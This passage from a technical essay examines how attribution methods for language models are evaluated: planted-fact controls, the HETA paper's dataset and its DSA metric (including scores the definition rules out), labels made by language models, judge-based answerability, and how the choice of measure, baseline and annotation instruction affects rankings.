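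The simplest control is to invent the fact. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) describes a test that inserts a random six-digit number into ordinary text and keeps only the cases where the model repeats it correctly. A model would guess the number correctly about once in a million attempts. For *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), researchers wrote passages about made-up people and places and confirmed that, without the text, the model answered questions about them only at chance level. The individual words don't have to be new. "Yin" appears in any large model's training data, but the model can't have learned from that data that "Yin" is the password to Hagazin.

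Designers who want to keep real facts can ask each question without the passage to check whether the model already knows the answer, as with reused question sets. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) did this for 1,386 questions whose documents could lead a small model to a right or a wrong answer. Without the documents, the model gave neither answer to 1,131 of them (82%) and answered 175 correctly. The paper treats this as a rough indication, not proof, that the model lacks the knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Some small models almost never produced certain facts, such as the author of a book, when completing a sentence, but they gave the right answer a higher probability than a random alternative at least half of the time. Guessing would also be right half of the time, so the lowest results mean little, but clearly higher ones suggest knowledge that sentence completion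 missed.

Recording the target's probability without the evidence is therefore better than checking only whether the answer is correct. If "Tokyo" has a probability of 0.9 with "Japan" in the prompt and 0.3 without it, the prediction depends only partly on "Japan".

Filtering out questions that a model can answer without the passage can also exclude too many, because a model that knows a fact may still rely on the passage when it has one. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a study of six models in which adding a passage, even an irrelevant one, made them abandon an answer they knew in over 60% of cases. This result is also a reason for caution about distractors, since unrelated text affected those answers.

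Another test keeps the passage but changes the evidence in it. *Encode Once, Answer Many* describes pairs of documents that share a question and differ only in the invented value given for one fact. That study stores documents in small sets of added model weights, but the pairs would work equally well in a prompt. If "Yin" becomes "Vin" in the secret message and the model's answer changes to match, the answer depends on that word. The study's second control pairs each question with a passage from an unrelated example, so the model should no longer give the correct answer.

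Swaps can also show which words in the planted sentence should be labeled as important. If the designer changes "Hagazin" in the message but not in the question, the model may well still answer "Yin", because the text contains no other password. An attribution method would then raise its hit ratio by crediting a name the model didn't need. Adding a password for a different place would make the name necessary. Judging by Liu's results, this should barely reduce accuracy as long as no two sentences give different passwords for the same place.

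Invented facts may change how a model handles a text, though. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced real names and other details in documents with fictitious ones, and models did worse even on questions whose answers stayed the same. An attribution method that works on a text about the invented zone of Hagazin may therefore perform differently on one about Japan.

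## Using language models to label important tokens

A designer who plants a passage knows which sentence contains the evidence, but not which of its words should score highly. Marking those words by hand would take roughly 340 hours for 2,000 items, at the pace of programmers who labelled coding tasks in about ten minutes each. Pramanik and colleagues instead used two language models to label the dataset they built for HETA (Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution), the attribution method they presented in 2026. They published the labelling instruction, the scoring formula and the results, and checking these against each other raises more doubts about the scores than about the labels.

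### Building the dataset

Each of the 2,000 items joins a passage from NarrativeQA, a collection of questions about stories, to a passage from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. The SciQ question comes last. In one example, the first passage describes a woman returning to her village after a winter storm, the second explains that photosynthesis mainly occurs in a plant's leaves, and the question asks where in the plant it takes place. The story is the distractor, and the science passage always contains the answer word for word. Some models will know the answer without reading the passage, so each model needs the memory check described earlier.

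GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking each received the instruction "Mark all tokens in the second segment necessary to correctly answer the question." A token counts as important only if both models marked it. Over the whole dataset, the F1 between the two sets of marks was 0.91 and Cohen's kappa was 0.89.

The attribution methods explain only the first token of the answer, which keeps later answer tokens out of the input. But the labels can cover the whole answer, which averages 2.3 tokens. If the answer is "carbon dioxide", the target is only "carbon", but the labels include "dioxide". A model may not need "dioxide" to produce "carbon", so a faithful attribution map could score lower for leaving it out.

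Because the science passage repeats the answer, most labels probably just mark where the answer appears. A script could search the passage for the answer and assign all the attribution to it, without running the model being explained. The comparison should include this script as a baseline. An attribution method that scores no higher than the script may still be faithful, but its score on this dataset isn't evidence of that.

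The methods may also not always have explained the correct answer. Pramanik and colleagues varied the settings that control how a model picks its next token, such as the temperature, and measured how much the scores changed. The DSA score (explained below) for Integrated Gradients changed by up to 2.3–3.3%, depending on the model. Integrated Gradients involves no randomness, so either the token or the probability it explained must have changed with the settings. If the token changed, some maps explained answers that the labels don't fit.

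### What HETA computes

HETA gives each input token a score built from three quantities:

$$\text{Attr}(x_i \to x_T) = M_T[i]\,\big(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i\big)$$

Here x_i is the input token and x_T is the target. The weights β and γ are both 0.5 in the main experiments.

- M_T[i] is a gate based on attention. It works like attention rollout but counts only the routes that end at the target. It also takes into account the size of the vectors that travel along those routes. The gate values for all tokens sum to 1.
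- S_i measures curvature. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the target's log-probability, which describes how its gradient changes. S_i adds up the absolute values of the entries that involve token i.
- I_i is the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after masking token i.

The curvature term is meant to catch tokens that a gradient misses. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate the problem with a unit that outputs x₁ + x₂ − 2 when this is positive and 0 otherwise. When both inputs are 0, the gradient is 0, yet raising x₁ to 2.1 raises the output to 0.1. The example shows how gradients can fail, but it does little to support using the Hessian, because the second derivatives at that point are also 0. The masking term is more likely to detect such an effect because it makes a large change to the input.

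None of the three quantities can be negative, so HETA scores can't be negative. HETA therefore can't mark evidence against the target, such as "commas" in the broken instruction discussed earlier. The lack of negative scores also limits the results HETA can get on its own dataset.

### Dependent Sentence Attribution

To score a map, Pramanik and colleagues introduced Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA). It is the attribution mass on the labelled tokens minus the mass on the story:

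$$\text{DSA} = \sum_{i \in L} a_i - \sum_{j \in N} a_j$$

L contains the labelled tokens in the science passage, N contains every token in the story, and a is a token's score after rescaling so that the scores over both passages sum to 1. Suppose a map gives the labelled tokens a total score of 0.5, the rest of the science passage 0.3 and the story 0.2. Its DSA is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Scores in the rest of the science passage are not directly added or subtracted.

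The rescaling leaves out the scores on the question. A second map might put 90% of its total score on the question, 5% on the labelled tokens, 3% elsewhere in the science passage and 2% on the story. After rescaling, its DSA is also 0.3. A benchmark that uses DSA should report the question's share separately so that readers can tell these two maps apart.

The definition above comes from the appendix. In the main text, the formula sums over "model-selected" important tokens in both passages, which could mean two other things. If the models in question are GPT-4o and GPT-5, the formula subtracts nothing, because neither of them marked any tokens in the story. If the phrase means the tokens that the attribution method itself scores highest, the labels play no part in the result. Suppose that in the first map above, the highest-scoring tokens are the labelled ones, another word in the science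 passage with a score of 0.2, and a word in the story with a score of 0.1. The same map then has three possible scores:

| Reading of the formula | Calculation | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled tokens minus the whole story | 0.5 − 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Tokens that GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked | 0.5 − 0 | 0.5 |
| Tokens that the attribution method scored highest | 0.7 − 0.1 | 0.6 |

The appendix definition is almost certainly the intended one, because an earlier workshop version, *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?* by Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, gives the main-text formula but describes the score in words as the mass on labelled tokens relative to the mass on the entire story.

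### Scores that the definition rules out

These are the published DSA scores. The last column, taken from the appendix, gives the F1 between each method's chosen tokens and the labels, averaged over the four models. It covers all the answer tokens, not just the first. "Peering" is the hidden-state matching method of Phukan and colleagues, and fAML, Progressive Inference and SEA-CoT are other recent attribution methods.

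| Method | GPT-J-6B | Llama-3.1-70B | Phi-3-Medium | Qwen2.5-3B | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 4.80 | 5.10 | 4.25 | 4.65 | 0.81 |
| ReAGent | 3.60 | 3.78 | 3.35 | 3.50 | 0.63 |
| SEA-CoT | 2.92 | 3.15 | 2.77 | 2.85 | 0.60 |
| Progressive Inference | 2.65 | 2.88 | 2.40 | 2.73 | 0.58 |
| fAML | 2.10 | 2.30 | 2.05 | 2.20 | 0.56 |
| ContextCite | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.14 | 0.55 |
| Peering | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.22 | 0.52 |
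| TDD | −0.31 | −0.27 | −0.36 | −0.29 | 0.54 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.34 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.31 | 0.49 |
| Attention rollout | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.52 | −0.41 | 0.38 |

HETA's DSA scores exceed 1, which is impossible under the definition. If no token has a negative score and all the scores sum to 1, the labelled tokens' scores can sum to at most 1, so DSA can't exceed 1 under any of the three readings of the formula.

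A method that produces negative scores could exceed that limit. For example, scores of 6 on the labelled tokens and −5 on the story sum to 1 and give a DSA of 11. That might explain some of the other high values in the table, but it can't explain HETA's. A last-minute printing error also seems unlikely, because an anonymous draft, also titled *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, contains the same rescaling rule and scores. The published appendix repeats the rule and reports more DSA values above 4. Some of these are averages over LongRA and two other datasets, none of which consists of a story followed by a labelled science passage, so it is unclear what DSA measured there.

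The tests of HETA's separate components raise another problem. Pramanik and colleagues ran them on GPT-J:

| Version of HETA | DSA |
|---|---|
| All three components | 4.70 |
| Curvature only | 2.97 |
| KL divergence only | 2.74 |
| Gate only | 2.21 |
| Curvature and KL divergence, no gate | 1.68 |

Adding two non-negative maps and rescaling the result gives a weighted average of the maps, and its DSA is the same weighted average of their DSAs. If curvature alone scores 0.4 on an item and KL divergence alone scores 0.2, the combination must score between 0.2 and 0.4. However, the combination's reported average is more than 1 point below the average of either component. An average over many items could fall below both only if the lower-scoring component tended to have more weight in the combined map, and a gap this large would require that to happen consistently.

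The simplest explanation is that the code used a different scale from the paper. If it multiplied every method's score by the same constant, the ranking would still be valid, but if the scale differed between methods, their DSA scores couldn't be compared. The F1 scores are all possible values, and they rank the methods in nearly the same order, with only Peering and TDD changing places. But the gaps between methods are different. ContextCite and fAML are 0.01 apart on F1 and more than 2 points apart on DSA for every model. F1 therefore gives some support to HETA's lead, but very little to the sharp division between methods that find the evidence and methods that don't.

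Pramanik and colleagues say they submitted scripts for reproducing every table and plan to release them. Anyone with the scoring script could test it in a few minutes by scoring a map with all its mass on the labelled tokens. The score should be exactly 1, and any other result would show how the scores are scaled.

### Evidence that always comes second

The science passage always follows the story and directly precedes the question. A method that favours recent tokens therefore gets a better DSA even if it can't recognise evidence. The photosynthesis example shows how large this advantage can be. Its story sentence has 15 words and its science sentence has 13. If "leaves" is the only labelled word and each word is one token, some very simple maps score as follows:

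| Map | DSA |
|---|---|
| Equal scores for all 28 words | −0.50 |
| All mass on the last word, "light" | 0 |
| Equal scores for the 13 words of the science sentence | 0.08 |
| All mass on "leaves" | 1 |

Ignoring the first passage raises the score from −0.50 to 0.08, which is higher than any published score for the five methods at the bottom of the results table. The exact baselines will differ because the passages in the dataset vary in length, but a designer can calculate them for every item without running a model.

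The fixed order can also unfairly penalise a method that tends to give a high score to the first token of any input, because that token always belongs to the story. The penalty would be smaller if the science passage came first, because the first token would usually be an unlabelled part of that passage.

Swapping the two passages in half of the items would separate attention to position from attention to evidence. The designer should report DSA separately for each order, since a single average could hide that a method succeeds only when the evidence comes last. Each model must also answer the reordered items correctly, or the labels may no longer apply. The designer could also put the science passage between two story passages, so that a preference for either end of the text wouldn't help.

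### Whether two models make good annotators

Two language models, not people, labelled the important tokens in the dataset, according to the ethics statement by Pramanik and colleagues. Yet in the abstract of the published paper, they claim that HETA outperforms other methods in "alignment with human annotations", and in the appendix they call the labelled tokens human-annotated. Until a human check shows that the models mark the same words as people do, good DSA and F1 scores are evidence of agreement with GPT-4o and GPT-5.

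High agreement between the two models shows that they interpreted the instruction in much the same way, but it is weaker evidence that their interpretation was right. OpenAI developed both models, and both followed the same instruction, so they may well make the same mistakes. Suppose a person would mark "Photosynthesis", "leaves" and "plant" as important in the question about photosynthesis, but both models mark only "leaves". The models would agree perfectly on that question while missing two of the three important words.

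Kappa adds little reassurance beyond F1 here. It corrects for chance agreement, which comes mostly from tokens that neither annotator marks, and F1 already ignores those tokens. When few tokens are marked, the two measures give almost the same value, so the scores of 0.91 and 0.89 amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

Keeping only the tokens that both models marked removes many words that one model included by mistake, but it also removes words that only one model correctly included. For example, if one model marks "leaves" and "plant" and the other marks "leaves" and "Photosynthesis", the label is just "leaves". The labels should therefore have high precision but lower recall.

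The appendix reports a check that fits this expectation, in which two experts labelled 200 of the items by hand. The experts also labelled about 93% of the tokens in the models' shared labels, and the shared labels included about 88% of the tokens that the experts considered important. The resulting F1 is about 0.90, almost the same as the agreement between the two models. Items have two or three labelled tokens on average, so sampling error could move each percentage by around three points, which wouldn't change the conclusion much.

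This is fairly good evidence that the model-made labels can replace human ones on this dataset. But the task is easy, because the experts only had to find the words that answer a factual question in a short passage that states the answer. The professional translators who labelled SCAT, by contrast, agreed with each other at an average F1 of only 0.52. Language models might agree with each other just as well on a task like SCAT's, and their agreement would then hide real disagreement among people.

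Pramanik and colleagues conclude that the remaining errors in the models' labels are unlikely to affect the ranking of the methods. They could test this by scoring every method again on the 200 items with the experts' labels. The ranking could change because, for example, a method that gives a high score to "Photosynthesis" gets no credit for it under the models' labels but would under human labels that include the word.

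Reporting how well the two experts agreed with each other would also make the check stronger. With an F1 of 0.90 between people and models, the models are about as reliable as another person if the experts also agreed at 0.90, but clearly worse if the experts agreed at 0.98. For a new dataset, at least two people should independently mark a random sample before they see the models' choices, following the same instruction as the models. The sample should include some items on which the models disagreed, because those show which correct words the shared labels leave out.

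Even a perfect match with human labels would show only plausibility. To check whether GPT-J used "leaves", the designer could replace it with "roots" in the passage, as with the planted passwords.

### Letting a language model answer from the top-scored words

A language model can also evaluate attribution maps without labelling any tokens. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called answerability, in which a second language model, the judge, receives only the words that an attribution method scored highest and tries to produce the original model's output from them.

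Noiser is a perturbation method. For each token, it adds random noise to the embedding and finds the largest amount that leaves the model's top prediction unchanged. It then takes the smallest of these limits and adds that amount of noise to each token in turn. A token's score is the resulting fall in the probability of the original output. Keeping the noise small is meant to avoid inputs unlike the model's training data, which deleting whole words often produces.

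The answerability test uses a dataset of factual sentences with the last word missing, such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "basketball". Ghasemi Madani and colleagues keep only the sentences that the model under test completes correctly. They then do the following:

1. Combine the scores of the tokens in each word to get one score per word.
2. Select the top 50% of the words.
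3. Give those words to the judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and ask it to predict the missing word.

The answerability rate measures how many sentences the judge completes correctly. The answerability score is the sum of the attribution scores of the selected words in those sentences only. Higher is better for both. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues report that Noiser outperforms existing methods on answerability.

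The procedure resembles the guessing game for Lambada, with a language model as the predictor. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues treat answerability as a measure of plausibility. Answerability doesn't establish faithfulness, because the judge is a different model from the one that produced the output. The models they tested have 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, while the judge has 70 billion and can probably recall far more facts. A small model might produce "basketball", a common sport, mainly because of the words "plays the sport of". A faithful map would highlight those words, but the judge might answer "football", and the map would fail the test.

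The judge's knowledge can also make the test too easy. The word "LeBron" alone is probably enough for it to answer "basketball", and if the test shows four of the seven words, a random choice includes "LeBron" 57% of the time. An attribution method's success rate is therefore informative only if it is much higher than the rate for a random half of the words. Useful baselines are the judge's success rates on random halves, on the lowest-scored half, and on no words at all. If the judge often succeeds with the lowest-scored half, the sentence contains enough clues in several places, and success with the highest-scored half is weak evidence that the ranking is good.

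Showing half of the words is a generous limit for short sentences. It treats a method that ranks "LeBron" first the same as one that ranks it fourth. Adding one word at a time until the judge succeeds, as in the Lambada game, would distinguish the two methods by also measuring how many words are necessary.

Another weakness of the answerability score is that it depends on how concentrated the attribution scores are. Suppose two methods choose the same four words, and the judge answers correctly both times. One method puts 90% of its attribution mass on those words and the other puts 60% there. The first gets a higher answerability score, although the judge was given the same text. Squaring and rescaling the second method's attribution scores would raise its answerability score without changing their ranking. The answerability rate doesn't have this problem and is easier to interpret.

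Invented facts would remove much of the judge's advantage. The test sentence could follow a short passage that assigns a random sport to a made-up athlete, and the attribution method could select words from both the passage and the sentence. The judge could then rarely name the sport unless the method had selected it from the passage. But this version would mostly test whether the method finds the answer word, which a text search can do as well. A harder version would describe the sport without naming it, for instance by mentioning a hoop and a backboard, so the judge would have to infer the sport from the selected clues.

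## Scoring attributions against labels and reading the result

Two benchmarks can apply the same labels to the same attribution maps and still rank the methods differently, because turning a map into a single number requires deciding what negative scores mean, how to combine the pieces of a word, what total to divide by and how many tokens to count as highlighted.

### From raw scores to one score per word

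Many gradient methods don't start with one number per token. They return a score for every dimension of the token's embedding. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares two common ways of combining these, the mean and the L2 norm. If u_k is the score for dimension k out of d, they are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} u_k, \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{d} u_k^2}$$

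Taking the mean of a token's scores keeps the sign but lets opposite contributions cancel, so scores of 3 and −3 average to 0. The L2 norm of the same scores is about 4.2, which shows how strongly the token affects the output but not in which direction.

If a map contains negative scores, the benchmark should treat them according to what the labels mark. *diagNNose* (2020), a software library for analysing language models, describes a model that failed to predict the correct verb form after the subject "athletes". The subject's contribution was too small to outweigh negative contributions from other parts of the input. Taking absolute values would count those parts as important evidence for the correct verb, although they made it less likely. When labels mark only evidence for the target, the benchmark should set negative scores to zero. Absolute values suit labels that cover influence in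 either direction, and signed labels need separate scores for each direction.

The next step is to match tokens to words, because people label whole words and models often split them. Suppose "photosynthesis" becomes three tokens with scores of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, and "leaves" is one token with a score of 0.15:

| Rule | "photosynthesis" | "leaves" | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.30 | 0.15 | "photosynthesis" |
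| Mean | 0.10 | 0.15 | "leaves" |
| Maximum | 0.12 | 0.15 | "leaves" |

Researchers use all three rules. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, sum the scores to preserve the completeness property of Integrated Gradients. *Learning to Explain* takes the maximum. Walker and Ewetz average when converting token scores into sentence scores. The sum tends to favour rare words, which have more pieces, while the mean penalises a word whose score falls mostly on one piece. *DePass* (2025), which presents another attribution method, notes that scores can spread across the pieces of a word, and that a high score on one piece may show what triggered the model's memory of the whole word.

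The choice between the sum and the maximum doesn't always matter. Ye and colleagues converted token scores into scores for whole examples both ways and found the same overall trend. For attribution mass, though, only the sum keeps the total unchanged.

A benchmark can convert the labels instead of the scores. Vafa and colleagues split each word in the human Lambada rationales into its tokens. A labelled word of three tokens then counts three times, so finding "photosynthesis" raises a method's score more than finding "leaves". Scoring whole words avoids this and makes results comparable between models that split words differently.

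Normalisation usually means dividing each score by the total, which depends on the tokens included. Nguyen found 36% of attribution mass on formatting tokens, much of it on the marker that begins the input. This marker is an attention sink, a token that attracts attention without carrying content. If the labelled words hold 10% of the whole map's mass and the question holds 25%, the labelled words score 0.10 when divided by the map's total and 0.40 when divided by the question's. An ineligible marker can also take a place among the top tokens, so the benchmark should remove it before ranking.

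### Cut-offs and measures

Most agreement measures compare the labels with a set of highlighted tokens, so the benchmark needs a cut-off. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the most common rule is to take the k highest-scoring features. The number k may be fixed or match the number of labels. Proietti and colleagues instead take the smallest set of words whose scores add up to a given share of the total. Vafa and colleagues add tokens until the model predicts the target.

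Let TP be the number of highlighted tokens that are labelled, FP the number of highlighted tokens that are not, and FN the number of labelled tokens that the method missed. Then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

F1 and intersection over union (IoU) always rank two maps of the same text in the same order, but F1 is higher for partial matches.

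Some benchmarks apply IoU to phrases. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) counts a labelled span as found if a highlighted span has an IoU above 0.5 with it, and then calculates F1 over spans. If the label is "the leaves of the plant", highlighting "leaves of the" is enough, with an IoU of 3/5, but highlighting only the answer, "leaves", is not.

Average precision needs no cut-off. It goes down the ranking and records the precision each time it reaches a labelled token:

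$$AP = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i \in L} \text{Precision}(r_i)$$

L is the set of labelled tokens, and Precision(r_i) is the precision when every token from the top rank down to token i's rank, r_i, is highlighted. The average of Precision(r_i) over L is a standard estimate of the area under the precision–recall curve, which ERASER uses for continuous scores, as the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) explains.

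Label mass is the attribution mass on the labelled tokens. Like average precision, it needs no cut-off, but it depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, while average precision depends only on the order.

There are also two ways to combine scores across texts. Suppose a method finds 10 of 20 labelled words in a long text, with 10 false positives, and both labelled words in a short one, with no false positives. Averaging the two F1 scores, 0.50 and 1.00, gives 0.75. *Learning to Explain* pools the counts from all texts before calculating F1, which here gives 24/44, or 0.55. Pooling gives long texts more weight, so a paper should state whether it pools or averages.

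### One example with two winners

Suppose people have labelled tokens 2 and 5 of an eight-token text, and two methods produce these maps:

| Token | 1 | 2 (labelled) | 3 | 4 | 5 (labelled) | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Map B | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Map A's two highest tokens are the labelled ones. Map B's are tokens 2 and 4, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The last column gives the average result if each map's scores are shuffled among the tokens:

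| Measure | Map A | Map B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, top two tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| IoU, top two tokens | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| F1, top three tokens | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| F1, tokens holding 90% of the mass | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.39 for A, 0.30 for B |
| Average precision | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Label mass | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

Map A scores higher on the top two tokens and on average precision, and map B scores higher on label mass. They tie on the top three. Under the 90% rule, map A needs seven tokens and map B only three, so map B scores better even though its ranking is worse.

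Map A identifies the labelled tokens but scores them only slightly higher than the rest. Map B puts more of its score on the labelled tokens, though nearly all of that advantage comes from one token. A is better for highlighting a few words for a reader, while B may be better for measuring how much of the score falls on irrelevant text, but only if the sizes of the two methods' scores are comparable. As with the answerability score, squaring and rescaling map A's scores would raise its label mass, in this case from 0.42 to 0.60.

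### How the stopping rule changes the Lambada result

On the annotated Lambada passages, attention averaged over all layers beat greedy rationalization after five tokens but lost when each method ran until its rationale was sufficient. The human rationales average six words, while the attention rationales were 48.7 tokens long on average. If each word is one token, a rationale of that length has an F1 of at most 0.22, even if it contains every word people chose. The reported average of 0.28 is higher, probably because some passages need far fewer tokens. At greedy rationalization's average length of 17.9 tokens, the maximum F1 would be 0.50 by the same calculation.

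A single badly ranked token can cause this. Suppose a method ranks five of the six words that annotators marked first, but the model can't predict the target without the sixth, which is in 49th place. The F1 is 0.91 after five tokens and 0.22 after 49, when the rationale becomes sufficient. The first score measures the top of the ranking, while the second reflects how much text the model needed in that order. Greedy rationalization chooses each token to bring the model closer to the stopping point, so it has an advantage under this stopping rule.

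A benchmark can show both the top of the ranking and the stopping point by plotting F1 against the number of tokens and marking where each method's rationale becomes sufficient.

### Baselines for label scores

A random baseline has to use the same measure and the same number of tokens as the score it is compared with. In the example, a score of 0.43 would be well above chance for F1 on the top two tokens but exactly at chance for average precision. The number of tokens matters for map A under the 90% rule, where an F1 of 0.44 is barely better than the 0.39 that seven random tokens would get. Proietti and colleagues, who measured the overlap between two sets of important words, drew 100 pairs of random sets with matching sizes at each cut-off.

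A recency baseline ranks tokens by how close they are to the target, and attribution methods often favour recent tokens too. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) reports that its own method's scores are usually too concentrated on the most recent token. Proietti and colleagues attributed next-word predictions in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and found sharp peaks on both the latest and the earliest words, so a baseline that favours the first few tokens is worth adding. They also report an attribution map's centre of mass, which is the average distance from the end of the context, weighted by attribution. Comparing it with the average position of the labels would show whether a method's success could come from position alone.

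The natural baseline for question answering is word overlap, which highlights every context word that also appears in the question, apart from common words such as "the". In the photosynthesis item from the HETA dataset, it would highlight "photosynthesis" and "plant". These two words are enough to choose the correct sentence without running the model, though the baseline misses "leaves". Outside label scoring, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that string matching and a version of LIME scored higher on a text-similarity measure because of direct word overlap. In their main comparison, Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA against nine other methods but none of these baselines.

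Agreement between people gives an upper reference point. The translators who labelled SCAT agreed with each other at an average F1 of 0.52, so a method with an F1 of 0.50 against one translator would agree with that translator about as well as another translator does. An F1 of 0.80 would need an explanation, such as a labelling rule that is easy to imitate.

### What a high or low score shows

A score well above the baselines shows that a method highlights words people consider relevant, which is useful for helping readers check an answer. A low score has at least three possible explanations, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which applies. The method may have missed what the model used, the model may have used something people wouldn't, or the labels may be incomplete.

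The argument against using human labels as a standard for models is that the labels record human reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes describes the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with one that looks wrong. A benchmark that rewards agreement with people would favour the misleading explanation.

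*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, notes that scoring attributions against labels assumes a model used the intended evidence if its prediction is accurate. The review repeats earlier advice to score only items that the model predicts correctly and with sufficient confidence. This removes cases where the labels clearly don't apply, but a model can still be right and confident for an unexpected reason.

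Defenders of label scoring reply that some tasks can be solved in only one way. *NormXLogit* (2024) uses the grammatical sentence pairs in BLiMP, where one word determines which verb form is acceptable, and claims to test faithfulness and plausibility together. If a model reliably chooses "writes" after "The sister of doctors", it presumably used "sister", because "doctors" would take "write".

*Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) bases its labels on the verb the model predicts. If the earlier text contains "people" and "polling station" and the model predicts "vote", "people" should score highly. If the model wrongly predicts "votes", "polling station" should score highly instead. This partly answers the objection that human labels can't explain errors, but it still assumes that the model got the verb's number from a noun.

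Even in simple sentences, a model can reach the right prediction in more than one way, as with "many people". Sarti and colleagues illustrate the standard test with "A report about the Impressionists has", where "report" is labeled even though "A" is also singular. They also point out that the test considers only pairs of words chosen for grammatical reasons, which leaves other dependencies in the same sentence unlabeled.

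The reply is therefore strongest when researchers have checked that the model uses the labeled tokens. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for classifiers in which researchers insert known shortcut words into the data, verify that the trained model uses them, and then test whether attribution methods rank those words near the top. The designer chooses the labels, as with planted passwords, but the verification step provides evidence that the model relies on the labeled words.

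### Testing human rationales on models

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested the labels themselves. They gave classifiers only the words people had marked, or everything except those words, and measured how far the probability of the original prediction fell. The experiments covered six datasets and four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a standard transformer at the time.

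Human rationales often had neither high sufficiency nor high comprehensiveness, though they should have had both if they were a gold standard for models. For RoBERTa, the most accurate model overall, their comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In five of the six datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler models.

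Annotators can leave out relevant words, and the effect differs by case. One annotator marked evidence for the claim that the album *No Way Out* was released in 1997 but left out the album's title. When the model was given only the marked words, its probability for its original verdict fell to almost zero. In an abusive comment, the annotator missed a second insult, so removing the marked words changed the model's output very little.

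Other results reflected the classifier's default prediction. In a dataset of personal attacks, the correct label for a harmless comment marks no words. One such empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971 because the model predicted "no attack" even from an empty text. Carton and colleagues therefore rescaled their measures using the model's prediction for an empty input, which mostly removed the high sufficiency of the harmless comments.

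The probability results can also make human rationales look worse than they are. In MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, RoBERTa answered more accurately when it saw only the sentences people had marked, although their sufficiency was 0.85. In E-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy dropped sharply when the model saw only the marked words. Retraining it on those words alone made the drop much smaller, so part of the drop came from the unfamiliar, shortened text and not from missing evidence.

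These results come from older classifiers, and nobody seems to have repeated the study on current generative models. The nearest equivalent in generation is the 2021 experiment on SCAT, where masking the words translators had highlighted hurt the original translation model's performance barely more than masking random words. Anyone reusing human labels would have to run such a test on the model they are studying.

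### How annotation instructions change the ranking

Labels also depend on who the annotators were and what they were asked to do. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, reviewed the seven datasets in ERASER and found none that documented both the annotators' qualifications and the detailed instructions they received. They then used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for paid online tasks, to collect new labels for 100 film review snippets and 100 commonsense questions.

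On the commonsense questions, workers with approval rates above 80% marked no words in about 17% of their submissions, although the instructions said such work would be rejected. Workers with rates above 95% marked no words in about 1.7% of theirs. Some of these workers still marked only the first words or apparently random ones, so Chiang and Lee chose annotators by hand for the main experiment.

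That experiment varied the instructions. For the film reviews, these are the average share of words people marked and the agreement of two attribution methods with the labels, measured with Cohen's kappa:

| Instruction | Words marked | Gradient norms | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark words that support the sentiment | 36% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Mark parts that support the sentiment | 32% | 0.39 | 0.42 |
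| Mark words whose removal would lower your confidence | 21% | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Mark supporting parts, with long phrases as examples | 45% | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Integrated Gradients does clearly better than the other methods when annotators are asked to imagine removing each word, but falls clearly behind when the examples encourage long phrases, even though the model and the attribution maps are the same. With 100 reviews, differences of 0.03 could easily be chance, but the range for Integrated Gradients, from 0.34 to 0.47, is harder to attribute to chance. The removal instruction also produced the best agreement between annotators. Most of the agreement patterns did not recur on the commonsense questions, where the model was right less than half the time.

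The scoring procedure probably raised every method's score. Chiang and Lee set k to the average number of words that the three annotators had marked, then kept the highest of the three kappas for each review. A method needed to match only one annotator, and taking the highest of three kappas would raise even a random map's score.

The wording of the instruction probably also affects labels made by language models. The instruction for the HETA dataset was to find tokens that were "necessary" to answer the question. Asking for "relevant" tokens would probably have produced longer labels and perhaps a different ranking.

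### Several sets of evidence, and answers the labels don't cover

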